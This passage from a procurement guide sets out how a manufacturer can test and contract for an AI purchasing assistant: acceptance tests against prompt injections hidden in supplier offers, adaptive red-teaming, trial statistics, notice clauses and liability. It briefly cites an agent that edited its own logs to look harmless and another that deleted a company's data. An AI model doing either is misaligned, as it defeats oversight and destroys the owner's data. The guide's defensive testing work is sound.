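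The vendor should also report false alarms from the same test run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations omit them. It gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but would be impractical because it wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. The tests should also resemble the buyer's work. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) warns that safety tests on a consumer chatbot may be of little use in judging a system for healthcare decisions. The manufacturer should likewise discount tests that did not include attacks hidden in PDFs.

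### An acceptance test for the purchasing assistant

Even good test results from the vendor don't cover the manufacturer's own archive, suppliers and settings, so the manufacturer should run its own tests of the assistant, or pay someone to, before putting it into use.

A business should write the pass marks before anyone adjusts the system prompt. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends this because a team that adjusts the prompt until the examples look good has no fixed standard to test against. Each new version must then meet every pass mark before it goes live. In the paper's example of an assistant that answers employees' policy questions, a version that improves on one measure but makes more unsupported citations is not released.

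The testers need a copy of the assistant configured as it will be in use. They fill its archive with invented contracts, each containing a unique price, so that they can trace a leaked price to its contract. A dummy mail server captures every outgoing message. The figures below are one reasonable choice for a mid-sized manufacturer, not an industry standard.

| Part | What the testers do | Pass mark |
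|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Run 60 past purchases with known answers five times each, including scanned, Turkish and Polish offers | 95% of runs correct, and 85% on the three-in-a-row measure |
| Hidden orders | Submit 300 different offers once each, every one with an injection that tries to leak a competitor's price | No leak |
| False claims | Submit 100 offers, each with one plausible lie, such as a price rise the manufacturer never agreed to | The assistant flags at least 90 or leaves the claim out of its comparison |
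| Adaptive attack | Outside specialists get 20 scenarios and up to 200 attempts at each, and see every reply | No leak or forbidden email; a full account of every distorted ranking |
| Staff misuse | From a clerk's account, try 50 ways to obtain the board's contracts | The archive search refuses all 50 |
| Degraded conditions | Repeat 30 ordinary tasks and 60 doctored offers under each fault | No leak; the assistant stops or only writes drafts if a protection is missing |
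| Switching off | Withdraw the assistant's access during ten tasks | No email leaves after one minute, and staff finish the work by hand the same day |

The three-in-a-row measure reveals inconsistency. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, estimates the chance that a task succeeds on all of *k* runs. It divides the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successful ones by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs. A comparison that came out right in four of five runs has an average of 80%, but its estimate for three runs in a row is 4/10, or 40%.

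Suppose the assistant gets 48 of the 60 purchases right every time and the other 12 right in four runs of five. Its average is 96% and its three-in-a-row score is 88%, so it passes on both measures. A clerk would still need to know which 12 purchases sometimes failed, because they may have something in common, such as prices per hundred.

The degraded conditions should include the faults that are likely in practice:

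- The injection detector stops responding.
- The fallback model answers instead of the main one.
- The archive search times out and returns nothing.
- The session has already run for 50 messages.
- The person who approves emails is away.

Testing what the system does when a detector fails is particularly useful. Some systems then let documents through unchecked because the vendor wanted to avoid interruptions, and nobody notices until someone runs the test.

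Every part of the test must run with the same settings. Otherwise the vendor could set its detector to block almost everything during the attacks and relax it for the ordinary work. The false-claims test has a more lenient pass mark than the others because plausible lies often fooled even the strongest model in Watson and colleagues' study. No vendor could honestly promise that no such lie will succeed, so the clerk has to check any claim that changes the price against the company's own records.

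### What 300 clean trials establish

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have not seen. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If the assistant leaks a price with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

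(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials the exact limit is 0.99%, so 300 trials without a leak are evidence that the leak rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. An assistant that leaked 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a leak about one time in twenty.

Lower limits require many more trials. Supporting a leak rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak. A limit applies only to the mix of offers in the test. If 30 of the 300 offers were in Polish, the result for Polish offers alone is compatible with a leak rate of nearly 10%.

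If one of the 300 offers causes a leak, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The vendor will then want to fix the flaw and run the same offers again. The second run shows whether the fix worked, but the vendor now knows which offers are in the test, so the manufacturer needs 300 new ones to test for the 1% limit again.

The trials must also be independent. Testers might write 30 doctored offers and run each ten times. If an offer that fails once tends to fail every time, those 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would, and the limit for 30 runs is about 10%.

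### Why an adaptive attacker weakens the inference

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. But a supplier who studies the manufacturer chooses attacks deliberately and keeps trying until one works. GPT-5 Mini's clean results on static attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study would have given a low upper limit on the attack success rate, but that limit would have been useless against their adaptive search.

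The adaptive part of the acceptance test should therefore count trials differently. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with its own budget, because each attempt depends on the ones before. By that count, the specialists' 20 scenarios of 200 attempts each are 20 trials, not 4,000. If the specialists break none, the upper limit on the share of similar scenarios they could break is about 14%, using the exact formula, which is better for so few trials. A vendor who counted every attempt would report a limit of 0.075%. The 14% limit also applies only to attackers with the same skill, information and budget as the specialists.

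Adding adaptive scenarios would narrow the limit, but specialists are expensive. For the worst outcomes, it makes more sense to rely on fixed rules outside the model, which the manufacturer can inspect and test directly, and to use the adaptive test to find mistakes in those rules.

A buyer can use the test result to estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) considers a stream of prompts in which only some are harmful. Suppose the manufacturer receives 50,000 attachments a year, one in 1,000 is hostile, and the assistant obeys 1% of the hostile ones. That gives an average of 0.5 successful attacks a year and about a 39% chance of at least one. The share of hostile attachments is a guess, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Despite that uncertainty, the manufacturer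 should plan for a successful attack even if the assistant does well in testing.

### When to test again

A test result goes out of date when the system changes, and a product can change a great deal while keeping the same name. TAIRC lists changes that may invalidate earlier tests: a new model version, a revised system instruction, an altered safety filter, a changed source of documents and a new subcontractor. For the purchasing assistant, the list should also include a new tool, a wider permission and a different fallback model.

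The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. After a revision to the system prompt, the manufacturer might rerun the ordinary tasks and try 100 new doctored offers. A new model, or a new tool that can send or change something, justifies the full test, including the outside specialists. The manufacturer should also run a small set of ordinary questions every day, because some faults appear without notice.

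The adaptive part should be repeated about every six months, even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers' models keep improving. Nobody has measured the best interval, and six months is a compromise between the cost of specialists and the pace of that improvement.

### Terms to put in the contract

The most useful model for a contract is a clause issued on 28 September 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US government agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October and covers purchases of large language model systems that handle government data. Private buyers can copy its deadlines, though they can't invoke the clause itself. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* set out those deadlines.

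| Event | When the vendor must tell the buyer |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as replacing the model | 30 days before |
| The model's developer announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days |
| A material change that weakens guardrails or worsens performance | Within 7 days |
| A security incident that may affect the buyer's data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

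Thirty days' notice is long enough to repeat most of the acceptance test. The seven-day term is less generous, because the buyer may learn that a safeguard was weakened only after the change. A private buyer could ask for advance notice of planned reductions in safeguards and keep the seven-day term for emergencies.

Legal 500 points out that a vendor who builds on another company's model depends on that company for news of changes and incidents. The manufacturer should ask to see the clause in the vendor's contract with the model developer that requires the developer to report them to the vendor. If the developer won't accept such a clause, the vendor can still promise to monitor the developer's announcements and run daily tests.

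The clause also covers logs. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent must provide a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail that the buyer's own software can read. The manufacturer should ask for more than a summary. The logs should show which documents the assistant read, every tool request, what the harness blocked, who approved what, and which model answered. The vendor should keep these logs where the assistant can't write to them, since an agent in AISI's July incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

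The contract needs deadlines for action as well as notice, and it helps to set separate ones for containment and repair. A vendor can usually switch off a dangerous feature long before it can fix it. Microsoft needed about four months to fix EchoLeak, but Cline removed its vulnerable sorting agent within 30 minutes of publication. The manufacturer might require containment within 24 hours and a repair within 30 days, with the right to leave without penalty if the vendor misses the repair deadline.

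These duties depend on how the contract defines an incident. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering whether the definition covers prompt injection, memory poisoning and misaligned behaviour, as well as break-ins. If it doesn't, a vendor that considers such behaviour intended, as ServiceNow did, may decide it has nothing to report.

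Two other parts of the GSA clause suit a private buyer. The first lets the government suspend its use of the model at any time. The second requires the vendor to support the export of data in standard formats and, when the contract ends, to delete what remains, including indexes, backups and any model weights adapted to the buyer's data. The manufacturer should settle these terms before signing, because a buyer that can't move its data has little power to enforce the other terms.

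### Who pays when the assistant causes a loss

Ordinary software contracts often leave the customer to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that standard indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, typically don't extend to an AI agent's actions. One of its examples is an agent that sends incorrect orders to a company's suppliers.

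Bennett Jones' *The Hidden Hazards of Vendor AI Terms and Conditions* reports that vendors who accept liability rarely accept more than the value of the contract, while the customer's liability often has no limit. Suppose the manufacturer pays €50,000 a year and the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees. If the assistant leaks prices and this costs the manufacturer €1 million, the manufacturer can recover at most €50,000, even if the vendor admits fault.

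Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares how common such terms are in a sample of AI vendors' contracts and in ordinary online software contracts, using data from the contract certification company TermScout.

| Term | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor limits its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
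| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

The differences in liability limits are small, and Mack doesn't give the sample size or the amounts of the limits. The gap in warranties is much larger and matters more to a buyer who has asked for proof. If the vendor demonstrates that the assistant can't email unknown addresses but doesn't warrant it, the manufacturer may have no claim when a later version can. The simplest remedy is to attach the configuration record and the acceptance test to the contract and have the vendor warrant that the product will keep passing the test.

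The manufacturer should seek firm promises about fixed controls and softer ones about the model, such as a duty to investigate and retest if the error rate passes an agreed level. Vendors object that nobody can guarantee the output of a system that varies from run to run. That is a fair reason to refuse a warranty that every comparison will be correct, but a much weaker reason to refuse one that the harness will block email to unregistered addresses, because the block doesn't depend on the model.

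The National Law Review recommends limiting the vendor's liability to a multiple of the fees, with a separate indemnity for the costs of a data breach. If the vendor refuses to cover inaccurate output, the buyer can use the refusal to bargain for better error detection or human review. This is often better for the buyer because it makes the loss less likely.

An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay. Honigman's *AI insurance gap* reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded AI-related losses in 2025 and 2026. A buyer should ask a small vendor for its insurance policy, including the exclusions, and check whether the buyer's own policy covers losses that an AI agent causes.

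### What the buyer has to do itself

A contract cannot transfer every duty to the vendor. Before asking the vendor for anything, the manufacturer should write down what the assistant is for, which decisions stay with people, and what the assistant must never do. Otherwise, the vendor will choose demonstration tasks that the assistant does well.

The manufacturer also controls the settings that determine how far an attack can spread. It connects the archive, maintains the register of approved supplier addresses and removes the accounts of people who leave. Even excellent permission controls from the vendor offer little protection if, to save time, an administrator gives the assistant access to the whole company drive.

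The manufacturer is also responsible for reviewing the assistant's work. Under TAIRC, a "human in the loop" counts as evidence of control only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to disagree. The purchasing clerk therefore needs the source passage beside each price and permission to delay an order while checking the price.

Backups must be stored where the agent can't access them. After an AI agent deleted its data, the company PocketOS had to rely on a three-month-old backup and rebuilt some of the missing records from emails and calendars, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The manufacturer can avoid this by making frequent backups under an account that the assistant can't use, and by practising restoring data from them.

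Someone must also be in charge when things go wrong. *Solicitation tips for AI*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, tells buyers to settle who is responsible for uptime, errors and incident response. At the manufacturer, this means naming one person who can switch the assistant off at night without asking permission, and another who knows the legal deadlines for reporting a breach.

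### What vendors withhold, and why

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. Published attack texts help criminals, a full description of a detector helps people get past it, and a test report may contain another customer's data. Vendors also have trade secrets to protect, and the June draft of the GSA clause made an exception for these in its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

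None of these reasons applies to the basic facts of a test. The date, the tester's name, the configuration, and the numbers of attempts and successes don't help anyone attack the product. For the rest, TAIRC suggests confidential annexes, controlled test environments and independent assessors. For example, the manufacturer's specialist could read the full report at the vendor's office, or bring the manufacturer's own doctored offers and watch the results. A vendor that refuses all of these probably has no test to show or one with bad results.

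Vendors also object to duties they can't carry out. PSC (2026), a trade association of US government contractors, told GSA that it was unworkable to pass the clause's duties down to developers of open-weight models. These developers may not know who has downloaded their models, and they never see the customer's data. If the purchasing assistant runs on an open-weight model, the vendor has to do the testing and monitoring itself, and the manufacturer should make sure the vendor has agreed to do so.

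### Bargaining power

Even the US government didn't get all the terms it wanted. GSA's first draft, in March 2026, banned foreign AI components. After heavy criticism from industry, GSA dropped the ban and narrowed the clause twice, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final version still overrides vendors' commercial terms, which very few private customers could achieve.

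A manufacturer with 20 licences will usually have to accept the standard contract. The Canadian law firm Torkin Manes recommends that customers bring their own list of AI terms and not simply accept the vendor's, but *When Vendors Add AI* (2026), its guide to doing so, concedes that the detail depends on the size of the deal and the room to negotiate. A small buyer should therefore concentrate on what it can get without changing the contract:

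- Documents that already exist, such as a system card or a penetration test summary, cost the vendor almost nothing to share.
- Settings are free. The manufacturer can turn off outgoing email and send the assistant's drafts by hand, whatever the contract provides.
- A short contract term limits the damage from bad terms, as long as the data can be exported.
- Several companies can share the cost of one test. A trade association could commission an adaptive test of a product that many of its members use.

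A small buyer can also run a smaller acceptance test. Two employees could doctor 100 offers from the archive in a few days, and if none of the attacks worked, the result would support a success rate below about 3%. This test wouldn't include attacks that adapt to the assistant's responses, so the assistant should have correspondingly less access. If the vendor won't restrict the assistant's powers, share any test results or allow the customer to test, the manufacturer can still buy it to compare offers from vetted suppliers, without giving it access to the archive or email. If that isn't worth the price, the manufacturer should choose another product.

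### Less for a low-risk tool

Demanding all ten proofs for every tool would waste money and annoy vendors, who might reasonably decide not to bid. The EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers have a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for the rest, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map* describes even the light version as excessive in many cases, such as when a system drafts marketing text for a department that reviews everything before publication.

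The full version of the EU model clauses doesn't set an attack budget or pass marks either, so a business that copies it still has to supply its own. It asks for appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises that part as little help to buyers.

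Suppose the manufacturer buys a tool that drafts product descriptions from its public catalogue. The tool reads nothing from outsiders, so an attacker has no way to inject instructions. It also holds no private data and can't send anything. The manufacturer needs secure logins, the vendor's promise not to train on the drafts without consent, notice of major changes and an employee who reads the text before publication. It doesn't need an adaptive test, which would cost more than any loss it could prevent.

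The drafting tool is low-risk because of what it can access, and an update can change that access. Buying for Victoria, the purchasing guidance of an Australian state government, recommends contract terms that prevent suppliers from adding new AI without the buyer's approval and require a way to disable it. If the drafting tool's vendor adds a feature that answers customers' emails, the manufacturer should keep the feature off until it has run the same tests on the tool as on the purchasing assistant.
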